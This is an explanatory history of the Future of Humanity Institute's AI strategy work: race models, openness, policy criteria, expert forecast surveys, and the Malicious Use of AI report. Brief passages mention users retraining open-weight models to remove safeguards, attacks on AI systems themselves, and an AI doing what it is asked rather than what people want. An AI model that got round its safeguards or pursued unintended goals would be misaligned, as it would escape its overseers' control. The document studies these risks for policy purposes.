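Such an agreement would be hard to enforce because, with e at 1, the loser gains nothing by staying out and might secretly start again. Armstrong and his co-authors also mentioned agreements as a way out of the equilibrium, so they and Ord differ mainly over how easily rivals could reach and enforce one. An agreement to share safety research would be less demanding, since a team can see whether its rival has published.

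Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), question the incentive to race more directly. Supporters of racing tend to treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses that game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer, that its rewards may be smaller than they look, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. An article in TIME similarly argues that one side can always get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but that the AI itself may win an AI race.

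The disagreement therefore depends on how bad each side thinks losing would be. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's perfectly safe AI no better than a catastrophe. Some governments may feel that way about each other, but it is an extreme view for a company to take of its competitors.

Later models also changed the result about information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines the same three conditions and finds that when capabilities are revealed, teams compete harder if they are close and relax if they are far apart. Both effects are already present in the 2013 model. In that model, a leader with a capability of 1.4 facing a rival with 0.3 would take every precaution if it knew the gap, but would choose a safety level of only 0.7 if it knew just its own capability. The later model can also give a small lead only a small advantage, whereas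 in the 2013 model the slightest lead decides the race. Races are generally at least as dangerous when small leads matter more.

Other researchers' models changed who suffers from a failure or what the loser gets. *To regulate or not* (2019) models development over many rounds. Careless developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a promise to share extremely large profits, which would make losing less painful, much as lower enmity does.

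*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cites the original model in arguing that developers who ignore safety may reach superintelligence first. It also cites a 2020 survey in which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety.

### What should AI developers share?

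Bostrom finished *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* in April 2016, soon after OpenAI was announced with a promise of openness, and published it in 2017. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted as many people as possible to have powerful AI so that no small group could dominate the rest. Bostrom asked whether that would make the world safer.

Bostrom usually used "openness" to mean releasing source code and publishing scientific ideas promptly. But a developer can also be open about its data, safety techniques, capabilities or goals, to different degrees. The most open laboratories of the time published papers and some code. A laboratory could go further and put webcams and microphones in its offices so that outsiders could follow every meeting.

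Bostrom thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term. Copying software costs almost nothing, so releasing it lets more people benefit. He expected the effect to be small because so much research was already public.

Over a longer period, a company that cannot profit from its discoveries may spend less on research, though it would still have some reasons to invest. Publishing attracts talented researchers who want a reputation, and doing original work helps a company's staff understand and use other people's. Bostrom guessed that one developer's decision to be more open would speed up progress, but he could not tell what a general rule requiring openness would do. He expected faster progress to do more good than harm in the near and medium term, through uses such as self-driving vehicles, at a time when road accidents were killing about 1.2 million people a year.

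For the long term, he considered the control problem and what he called the political problem, which was how to get the people who control very powerful AI to use it for the common good.

The speed of AI progress matters a great deal to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, because almost 1 per cent of them die each year and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about existential risk. Bostrom thought openness would change the speed of progress only modestly, so he considered its effect on competition more important.

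If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. In the race model, this would lower µ and add teams, both of which usually increase the danger. Bostrom gives the example of a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of an AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead could wait and still be ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind. A safety method that makes an AI run a hundred times slower poses the same difficulty.

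As OpenAI hoped, closer competition would also make it less likely that a small group could keep the benefits for itself. But Bostrom doubted that having many AIs would keep people in control. Systems built from shared code might all have the same flaw. Rival powers might fail to agree on limits to dangerous weapons, or on how many digital workers to create and how to treat them. On balance, he thought closer competition would probably increase existential risk.

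Openness could help with safety in other ways. Developers get more chances to test a system's abilities than its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. They may therefore need outside critics more for safety than for performance. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI would also give competitors less reason to hurry.

| What a developer shares | Benefit | Danger | Bostrom's judgement |
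|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and code | Useful technology spreads faster | Closer competition before superintelligence | Good now, possibly harmful later |
| Safety techniques | Any developer can use them | They may reveal other technical details | Good, if little else leaks |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | The race may intensify | Mixed |
| Goals and governance | Rivals and the public have more reason to trust the project | None that he stressed | Generally good |

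A developer might gain the advantages of both openness and secrecy by being open early and secretive later. But Bostrom noted that if a developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, nobody can rely on it to share the benefits of superintelligence.

FHI called the paper the first thorough study of openness in AI with existential risk in mind. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported that safety researchers still disagreed about openness. Krakovna also thought many people were right to fear putting the power to create general AI into a few hands.

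The open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 are a partial test of Bostrom's reasoning. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone run and modify the model. Publishing weights gives competitors more than publishing code and ideas does, because they also get much of what the developer's computing power and data produced.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones. A leading company that stopped for six months to work on safety could therefore lose much of its advantage, as Bostrom had feared. Openness is only part of the reason, because the leading closed developers are also close to one another in capability. OpenAI now keeps its strongest models closed, a change of policy that Bostrom had considered.

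Outside researchers have benefited too, since they can examine and alter open-weight models in ways that closed developers rarely allow. But users can also retrain these models to remove their safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Bostrom paid less attention to this danger, which is now central to the debate and would matter even without a race between developers.

### Criteria for AI policy

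In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (December 2016), Bostrom and his colleagues Dafoe and Flynn asked what any policy on superintelligence should aim for. They started from the ways superintelligence would differ from ordinary political problems and derived "desiderata", considerations that deserve more weight than they get in other areas of policy.

A revised version appeared as a book chapter in 2020. *Public policy and superintelligent AI* sorts the desiderata into four groups: efficiency, allocation, population and process.

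Efficiency includes getting the benefits of AI without undue delay, investing enough in safety, and being able to coordinate if the technology turns out to be dangerous. Allocation concerns who receives the benefits. Everyone would be exposed to the risks of superintelligence, so everyone should receive some of the gains. If the gains were enormous, a tiny fraction of them could satisfy a great many people's wishes.

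The population criteria concern digital minds. If some programs can suffer, their owners might mistreat them, and copying them could be so easy that their numbers grew out of control. The process criteria concern how people make decisions. Wisdom and a willingness to reconsider basic assumptions matter more than usual when experience is a poor guide.

These criteria are meant for people with very different political views. Bostrom and colleagues compare them to a vector field, like a weather map with arrows showing the wind at each place. Each person starts from a different political position, and the criteria give a direction to move from there. For instance, someone who wants low taxes and someone who wants a generous welfare state could both accept that people exposed to a new risk deserve some compensation, but disagree about the amount.

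This is why the paper contains criteria and no recommendations. Recommending a specific policy would have required predicting an unknown technology and choosing between competing values. The paper was also meant to address states, companies, investors and campaigning organisations, which have different powers.

The disadvantage is that the criteria cannot settle conflicts between them. For example, delaying a powerful system leaves more time for safety research but postpones the benefits. Without weights for the criteria, a government could use the list to find something it had overlooked, but not to decide how long to wait.

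A LessWrong reader made a similar complaint in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*. He could not tell how much of the complete list of desiderata Bostrom and his co-authors thought they had found, or why the list was worth drawing up at that stage. Dafoe did much of the work of turning such criteria into research questions in the agenda he wrote for FHI's governance programme from 2017.

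### Lessons from the atomic bomb

Ord used history in place of evidence about superintelligence. He drafted his report in 2016, but GovAI, the successor to FHI's governance programme, did not publish it until November 2022.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) chose this case because scientists knew in advance that the technology could change the world. All five major powers in the Second World War also tried to build it, so historians can compare their choices.

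The American programme took six and a half years from the discovery of fission and cost $1.83 billion, about nine days of US war spending. For three of those years it made little progress under a poorly run committee. It spent more than a hundred times as much in the three years after the government fully committed.

Secrecy had mixed results. The physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Yet Soviet scientists had published an accurate measurement in a leading journal, and the Germans seem not to have noticed.

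Spying was more effective. Soviet agents obtained an estimated 10,000 typed pages, which probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. Ord calculates that important ideas leaked from the British and American programmes about two months to two years after each breakthrough.

Bostrom concludes that if competitors can steal the main ideas within months, safety research has to go on alongside other AI research. Some people had suggested building more powerful AI first and working on control just before it became dangerous, but the leader would then have little time left for that work. The risk of theft also weakens the case for secrecy in his analysis, since a closed laboratory may keep its lead for less time than it expects.

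The report includes an early example of existential risk assessment. In 1942 Edward Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Further calculations convinced Teller and his colleagues that it was impossible, but wartime secrecy prevented outsiders from checking. Ord is not entirely reassured, because in 1954 scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, misjudged the behaviour of one form of lithium, and a test bomb released three times the energy they had predicted. He recommends appointing one team to argue against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently.

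Ord also found a case that conflicts with the race model's result about information. American scientists knew little about the German programme and feared that it might use radioactive material to poison Allied food. This ignorance encouraged dangerous research, and by 1943 they were studying such weapons themselves. But if the Germans had known in 1942 how serious the American effort was, they would probably have expanded their own programme instead of cutting it back. Ord concludes that news of a close rival usually speeds up a race and news of a distant one slows it down, which fits the later model of information hazards.

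He warns readers not to assume that AI will follow the same course as the atomic bomb. Governments built the bomb as a weapon during a total war, while companies may well build advanced AI for profit in peacetime. He suggests also studying other cases, such as radar, the space race and the sequencing of the human genome.

Some of Ord's history is also open to dispute. He writes that Roosevelt demanded Japan's "unconditional" surrender because of a slip of the tongue in January 1943, and treats this as an example of how much one person's mistake can matter. But Roosevelt had told his military chiefs earlier that month that he supported the idea, and the notes for his press conference contained the phrase. Ord replied that he had followed the historian Richard Rhodes, and accepted that the other sources made the story less clear.

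### The shortage of evidence

None of these papers measured how AI developers behave. The race model needs values for enmity and for the importance of ability, and nobody knows how to measure either for a real company. Its percentages also depend on convenient assumptions, such as that every level of capability is equally likely.

Under one of the formulas, when each of two teams knows only its own capability and µ is 1.5, the chance of disaster approaches 15 per cent as enmity falls towards zero. This is odd, because both teams would choose complete safety if there were no enmity.

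Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a better model could include different levels of enmity, uncertain information or a race that unfolds over time, but they thought the simple model gave useful insights. This is a fair defence of the model's broader conclusions, such as the benefit of reducing enmity, but not of its exact figures. The conclusion about information, which they found most surprising, has held up less well.

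A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* raised a more basic objection, that teams may have to make an AI safe in some respects before it is useful to them. In the model, every precaution slows a team down, but in practice a customer may refuse to buy a system that does not follow instructions. Competition would then encourage some kinds of safety work, though not necessarily the kinds that prevent rare catastrophes.

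Bostrom anticipated the worry about evidence, writing that definitive answers to such questions are usually impossible and that he aimed only to identify the relevant considerations and judge roughly how much they matter. His essay does this well, but it gives readers almost no way to check the weights he assigns. A careful reader could accept every step and still decide that a small group seizing power is a worse danger than a close race.

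*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which people competed with an opponent and chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, as the 2013 model would suggest. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which the model leaves out because its teams choose only once. The experiment supports the idea that competition can make people take risks they would otherwise avoid, but it cannot show how a company with lawyers, regulators and billions of dollars at stake would behave.

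## What did FHI's surveys of AI experts find, and were the forecasts any good?

In 2012 and 2013, while Nick Bostrom was working on *Superintelligence*, he and his FHI colleague Vincent Müller surveyed AI researchers about the future of AI. In 2016 Katja Grace, an FHI research associate, led a larger survey with a better sample.

### Four groups of experts

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which might have put some people off. Each respondent gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science.

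| Group | Asked | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Participants in FHI's 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited living AI researchers | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
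| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

People from the Oxford conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies and strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. Most of them were trying to build general AI, so they had more reason than most to expect it. On average, they also gave a 24 per cent chance that HLMI would lead to an existential catastrophe, compared with 8 per cent among the most cited researchers.

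Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought the subject misguided would be less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that those who hadn't replied expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to settle whether the sample was biased. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" of experts and that the results were not well-founded predictions.

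### The argument in MIT Technology Review

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, attacked both the survey and Bostrom's use of it. In *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*, Etzioni (2016) blamed Bostrom's influence for a run of frightening headlines and complained that Bostrom's data came from unrepresentative groups. Etzioni had done his own poll that March, in which the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition.

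Eighty fellows, or 41 per cent, replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years and 25 per cent never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 92.5 per cent of the fellows.

Allan Dafoe, then still at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was dangerous. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, yet he was one of the best-known people warning about the risk. They argued that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore any danger from climate change that is more than 25 years away. Bostrom's book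 did not depend on superintelligence arriving early either, and Bostrom thought the survey medians gave too little weight to late arrival dates.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, and the two polls do not conflict. The most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median date of 2050 for HLMI and only even odds that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years after that, so most of them would presumably also have told Etzioni "more than 25 years".

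In their reply, Dafoe and Russell wrote that more than half of the most cited researchers who responded saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome. But only 29 of them had responded, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people, and "bad" included results far milder than extinction. Etzioni had a higher response rate from a comparable group, but his question was cruder, because "more than 25 years" covers both 26 years and a thousand. One of his complaints was mistaken as applied to Müller and Bostrom's paper, which does give the response rates and the wording of the questions.

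Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still disagreed with Dafoe and Russell about many details, and wrote that "time will tell".

### Machine learning researchers in 2016

Meanwhile Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe, Owain Evans and another colleague had surveyed a much better-defined group for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views would not be especially likely to take part, and they paid participants. In May and June 2016, 352 people (21 per cent) replied.

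Grace and her colleagues used public information to compare respondents with a sample of people who had not replied. The respondents were somewhat more junior and had fewer citations on average, but neither seniority nor citations predicted how soon someone expected HLMI. Forecasts differed greatly by where people had studied. Those with a first degree from Asia gave a 50 per cent chance of HLMI within 30 years, and those with one from North America gave the same chance within 74 years.

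Grace and colleagues defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring unaided machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They fitted a curve to each respondent's estimates and averaged the curves, which gave a 10 per cent chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by 2061. If one respondent gives an 80 per cent chance by 2050 and another gives 20 per cent, the aggregate is 50 per cent, which neither of them believes.

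Some respondents instead had to say when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their aggregate forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this within 122 years. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task.

In a follow-up paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found a similar gap in two later surveys but did not know why. One difference is that people asked about occupations had to start by estimating dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking of a job that machines would take over last. That may have reminded them of difficulties that the word "task" does not bring to mind.

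The median respondent in 2016 gave HLMI a 20 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad one, "e.g. human extinction". Bostrom's fast transition seemed possible but unlikely to respondents, who gave a median 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of HLMI. The median was the same in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

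Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Seventy per cent thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. The blog Slate Star Codex suggested that researchers found the danger plausible and doubted only that it was very useful to work on it yet.

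### How the task forecasts turned out

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. These forecasts are much easier to check than the ones about HLMI. The table shows the year in which respondents saw a 50 per cent chance of success, and what happened.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | A program beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | About right |
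| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | No robot could do so by then | Too optimistic |
| Translate as well as an untrained fluent speaker | 2024 | Language models could by about then | About right |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | Language models could by 2022 | Slightly too cautious |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Language models could by 2023 | Slightly too cautious |
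| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | AI did so in 2025 | About 25 years too cautious |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Largely achieved in 2026 | More than 30 years too cautious |

The errors in the mathematics forecasts are too large to excuse, even though a 50 per cent forecast is not wrong merely because the event comes a few years early or late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, in which the best student had scored 90. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward.

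"Largely achieved" is a fair description of the last row because the survey also required the AI to do this routinely and to come up with the theorems itself, whereas people had posed the most famous problems that AI solved in 2026. Still, those problems were far harder than the ones solved in the average journal article.

Researchers still did not see this coming years later. In 2023, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, which would mean waiting until the 2040s at the earliest for the solution. Even in 2025, experts on a Forecasting Research Institute panel disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave an 81 per cent chance and another quarter only 30 per cent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

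The 2016 respondents were most cautious about the automation of their own work. Depending on where they had studied, they expected AI research to be automated in 80 to 124 years, compared with 31 to 46 years for surgery and 10 to 13 for truck driving. The truck-driving forecast does not come due until about 2027, but later respondents have already given a later date.

### Later surveys

In 2019 another team surveyed some of the same people again, along with new ones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their forecasts for HLMI had hardly changed, but that they expected an AI to write a bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 respondents had said 2049. Grace repeated her own survey in 2022 and 2023, after the first language models had become popular.

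| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do all jobs | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
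| Share who wanted more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey sampled researchers who had published in six venues instead of two, but this does not explain the change, since those from the original two venues gave much the same answers as everyone else.

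Forecasts for many individual tasks moved in the opposite direction. Of the 18 tasks that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 now had later dates. Part of this shift was unavoidable, because the researchers kept old tasks on the list even if AI could already do them, and respondents had to give dates in the future. The forecast for a task once expected by 2020, such as winning at poker, could therefore only move later.

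Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but the results were not yet out when AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) appeared in October 2025. Sandle (2026) reported on a different survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, published in November 2026. More than half of the AI researchers in that survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 per cent of Grace's respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two figures suggest that worry has grown, but they don't measure by how much, because the questions and samples differ.

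### Opinions and dates

These surveys are good evidence about what AI researchers think. Sceptics can no longer credibly say that only philosophers and a few eccentric engineers take the danger seriously. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

The most obvious objection is that worried people are more likely to fill in such a survey. AI Impacts answers that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5 per cent for extinction or something similar. This is a good answer, but it also means that many respondents were estimating the probability of something they had hardly considered. The 5 per cent therefore shows that they would not rule out a catastrophe, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is.

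Other groups have given quite different numbers. In a 2022 study that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and forecasters with a strong record on other subjects gave 0.38 per cent. Answers from members of the public differed by a factor of almost a million depending on the form of the question.

The dates are less reliable still. In 2023, people asked when HLMI would reach a 50 per cent chance gave an aggregate answer of 17 years, while the aggregate was 34 years for people asked how likely HLMI was by particular years. This difference comes purely from the wording, and anyone using the surveys for planning has to allow for it.

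Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts did better than professional forecasters but still expected too little. Short-range forecasts of a particular test score can be much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared one-year forecasts with the results on five tests related to AI research, and the median forecast was mostly accurate. Those forecasters had current scores and a recent trend to extend, neither of which exists for a machine that can do everything.

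## How did FHI try to influence governments and companies?

FHI's researchers advised several governments in these years. In the best documented case, Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence on the future of AI to a committee of British MPs on 24 May 2016.

### Evidence to the House of Commons

The Science and Technology Committee, which scrutinises government policy on science, had opened an inquiry into robotics and AI that March. It had asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy, and the government could not produce one. The committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind.

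One of the submissions came jointly from FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, a policy group that FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism. They proposed a "Warnock-style" commission, after the inquiry that Mary Warnock led in the early 1980s into the ethics of in-vitro fertilisation.

In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Cotton-Barratt advised MPs not to try to settle the long-term questions yet. But because rules tend to last, he wanted legislators to ask whether the ones they were writing for current systems would still work for much more capable ones. He also called for more research on how to tell why a system reached a decision. He would have considered such research premature for most technologies, since it gets easier once people have something to study, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so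 large.

The MP Matt Warman asked whether AI needed an ethics council of its own. The government had already agreed to set up a council on the ethics of data science, and Cotton-Barratt thought that was probably enough for now, although MPs might have to return to the question in a few years.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee went further in *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (October 2016), recommending a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would draw up principles for developing and using AI, and advise the government on any limits that needed regulation. The committee quoted Cotton-Barratt on transparency, medical privacy and Britain's lead in research on the subject, and cited the joint submission in the discussion before the recommendation.

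FHI therefore deserves some credit, but the committee might well have recommended a commission without hearing from it, because others were asking for much the same thing. The campaign group Future Advocacy also wanted a commission like Warnock's. Nesta, a foundation that promotes innovation, had argued in February for a "Machine Intelligence Commission". Nick Jennings, who spoke for the Royal Society at the same hearing as Cotton-Barratt, praised the Warnock inquiry as a model too.

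### What became of the commission

In its review of 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute reported that the government had announced in January 2017 that it intended to create the commission. This seems to be a mistake. The government did respond on 16 January, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. Three days later the British Academy (2017) welcomed a "signal" that the government would draw on expertise, but did not mention a commission. In a report published by the UK Parliament in May 2018, the committee recalled that the government had answered its proposal by pointing to work at the Royal Society and the British Academy.

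The inquiry did not prompt that work either, since the Royal Society (2016) said on the day the MPs' recommendation came out that the work was already in progress. The two academies published their report in June 2017, and the committee later complained that it set out important principles for protecting data but did not deal with algorithms more generally. Tech Monitor reported that the Alan Turing Institute had written to say it would like to lead the creation of the commission, but the commission did not exist.

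In November 2017 the government announced three other bodies: an industry-led AI Council, an Office for AI to support it, and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation with £9 million. The centre came closest to what the MPs had wanted, because its job was to review how the country governed data and AI and to advise ministers. FHI can claim very little credit for it. Several groups had asked for something similar, the government had not adopted the MPs' version, and Cotton-Barratt had not pressed for a separate body.

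FHI gained a reputation as a source of witnesses. Bostrom appeared with two computer scientists, Wendy Hall and Michael Wooldridge, before the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume* numbers their questions from one to eight, so they were apparently its first witnesses. Sandberg names eight people from FHI who spoke to Parliament over the years.

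### Other governments and companies

FHI's other contacts left less of a record.

| Contact | What FHI did | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations, October 2015 | Bostrom spoke on AI and international security | None reported |
| Finnish government, 2016–2017 | Held a workshop in Oxford and meetings in Helsinki, some at the president's office | A report on existential risk with three proposals |
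| European Parliament, 2016 | Niel Bowerman gave evidence on the ethics of AI to the legal affairs committee | None reported; the committee was working on civil law rules for robots |
| White House, 2016 | Answered a public request for information on the future of AI | None reported |
| Partnership on AI, 2017 | Joined an organisation founded by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft to agree on good practice | Membership |

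The Finnish project produced the most. According to FHI, its researchers reviewed more than a hundred possible policies and chose three that governments could easily adopt: joint planning for extreme pandemics, better governance of geoengineering, and institutions to represent future generations. None was about AI. FHI had so far drawn up criteria for AI policies but few actual policies.

In 2016 FHI staff gave talks at the Bank of England, Audi and the software company SAP, received two delegations from Japan's trade ministry, and consulted with the British prime minister's office and the American military's research agency. President Obama discussed Bostrom's work in an interview with Wired. These contacts show that powerful people were willing to listen, but FHI did not report that any of them made a decision differently as a result.

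### The workshop on bad actors

FHI's most ambitious attempt to reach policymakers and AI developers together began with a two-university workshop on "bad actors" and AI, planned under SAIRC. In February 2017, more than 30 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons, counterterrorism and other fields met in Oxford. CSER and the Leverhulme Centre helped organise the workshop, and FHI expected people from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, to attend.

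A year later the organisers published the results, with further research, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led a group of 26 authors. Seven belonged to FHI and three, including Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

Unlike most of FHI's work on AI, the report dealt with the near future. Brundage and his co-authors considered only technologies that already existed, at least as early demonstrations, or were plausible within five years. They covered only deliberate harm, leaving out accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers, though they called such threats "real, important, and urgent".

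### How AI changes threats

Their argument starts from some general properties of AI. A trained system can often do a task more cheaply than a person, and its owner can run many copies. Other programmers reproduce many new algorithms within days or weeks. AI can also put distance between attackers and their victims. Military drone operators still have to watch their targets, and they often develop post-traumatic stress. Removing that experience might make some people more willing to attack.

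Email fraud shows how these properties combine. A swindler who sends everyone the same message puts almost no work into each victim but seldom succeeds. A message that seems to come from the victim's colleague works better, but takes time to research and write. If software does the research and writing, the swindler can send convincing messages to many people. More criminals can then carry out such attacks, each can do so more often, and people who were not worth the effort before become targets.

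Brundage and colleagues called this the expansion of existing threats. They also expected new threats, some because AI can do things that people can't, such as steering every drone in a large swarm. Others would exploit weaknesses in victims' own AI systems, such as a self-driving car that might misread a slightly altered road sign. Finally, they expected the typical attack to become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI.

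They applied this to three kinds of security.

| Domain | Threats that AI may expand | Threats that AI may introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Cyberattacks that now take a lot of skilled labour | Impersonation with synthetic speech; attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Physical | Attacks with drones and other machines | Drone swarms; sabotage of self-driving vehicles |
| Political | Surveillance, propaganda and faked video | Manipulation based on automated analysis of people's moods and beliefs |

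The political threats worried them most in authoritarian states, though they also feared for truthful public debate in democracies.

All these predictions assume that defenders do not respond adequately. A program that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner as well as a burglar, and Brundage and his co-authors did not settle which side would benefit more in the long run. They made four main recommendations:

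- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent and limit malicious uses.
- AI researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and warn the people concerned when they can foresee harm.
- The field should borrow good practice from subjects with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

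This is sensible advice, but a government could accept all of it without changing any laws. The list of subjects for further research was more specific and included hiring people to stage attacks and find weaknesses, agreeing on how to disclose flaws in AI systems responsibly, and building more secure hardware.

The Commons committee cited the report in May 2018, within three months of its publication, in a footnote to a sentence about how fast machine learning was growing.

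### The forecasts and the record of 2025–2026

The forecast that AI would expand existing cyberattacks has held up well. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other companies' models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com reported that AI probably played a part in many of them.

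However, the British centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It also found that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them, which is some evidence against the prediction that attacks would become especially effective. The attacks also became common later than a reader in 2018 might have expected, since Brundage and colleagues considered only the five years to early 2023.

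They were right that AI would speed up the search for flaws in software. Clubic reported that researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited only about 1.4 per cent of them, but that share hadn't changed, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled.

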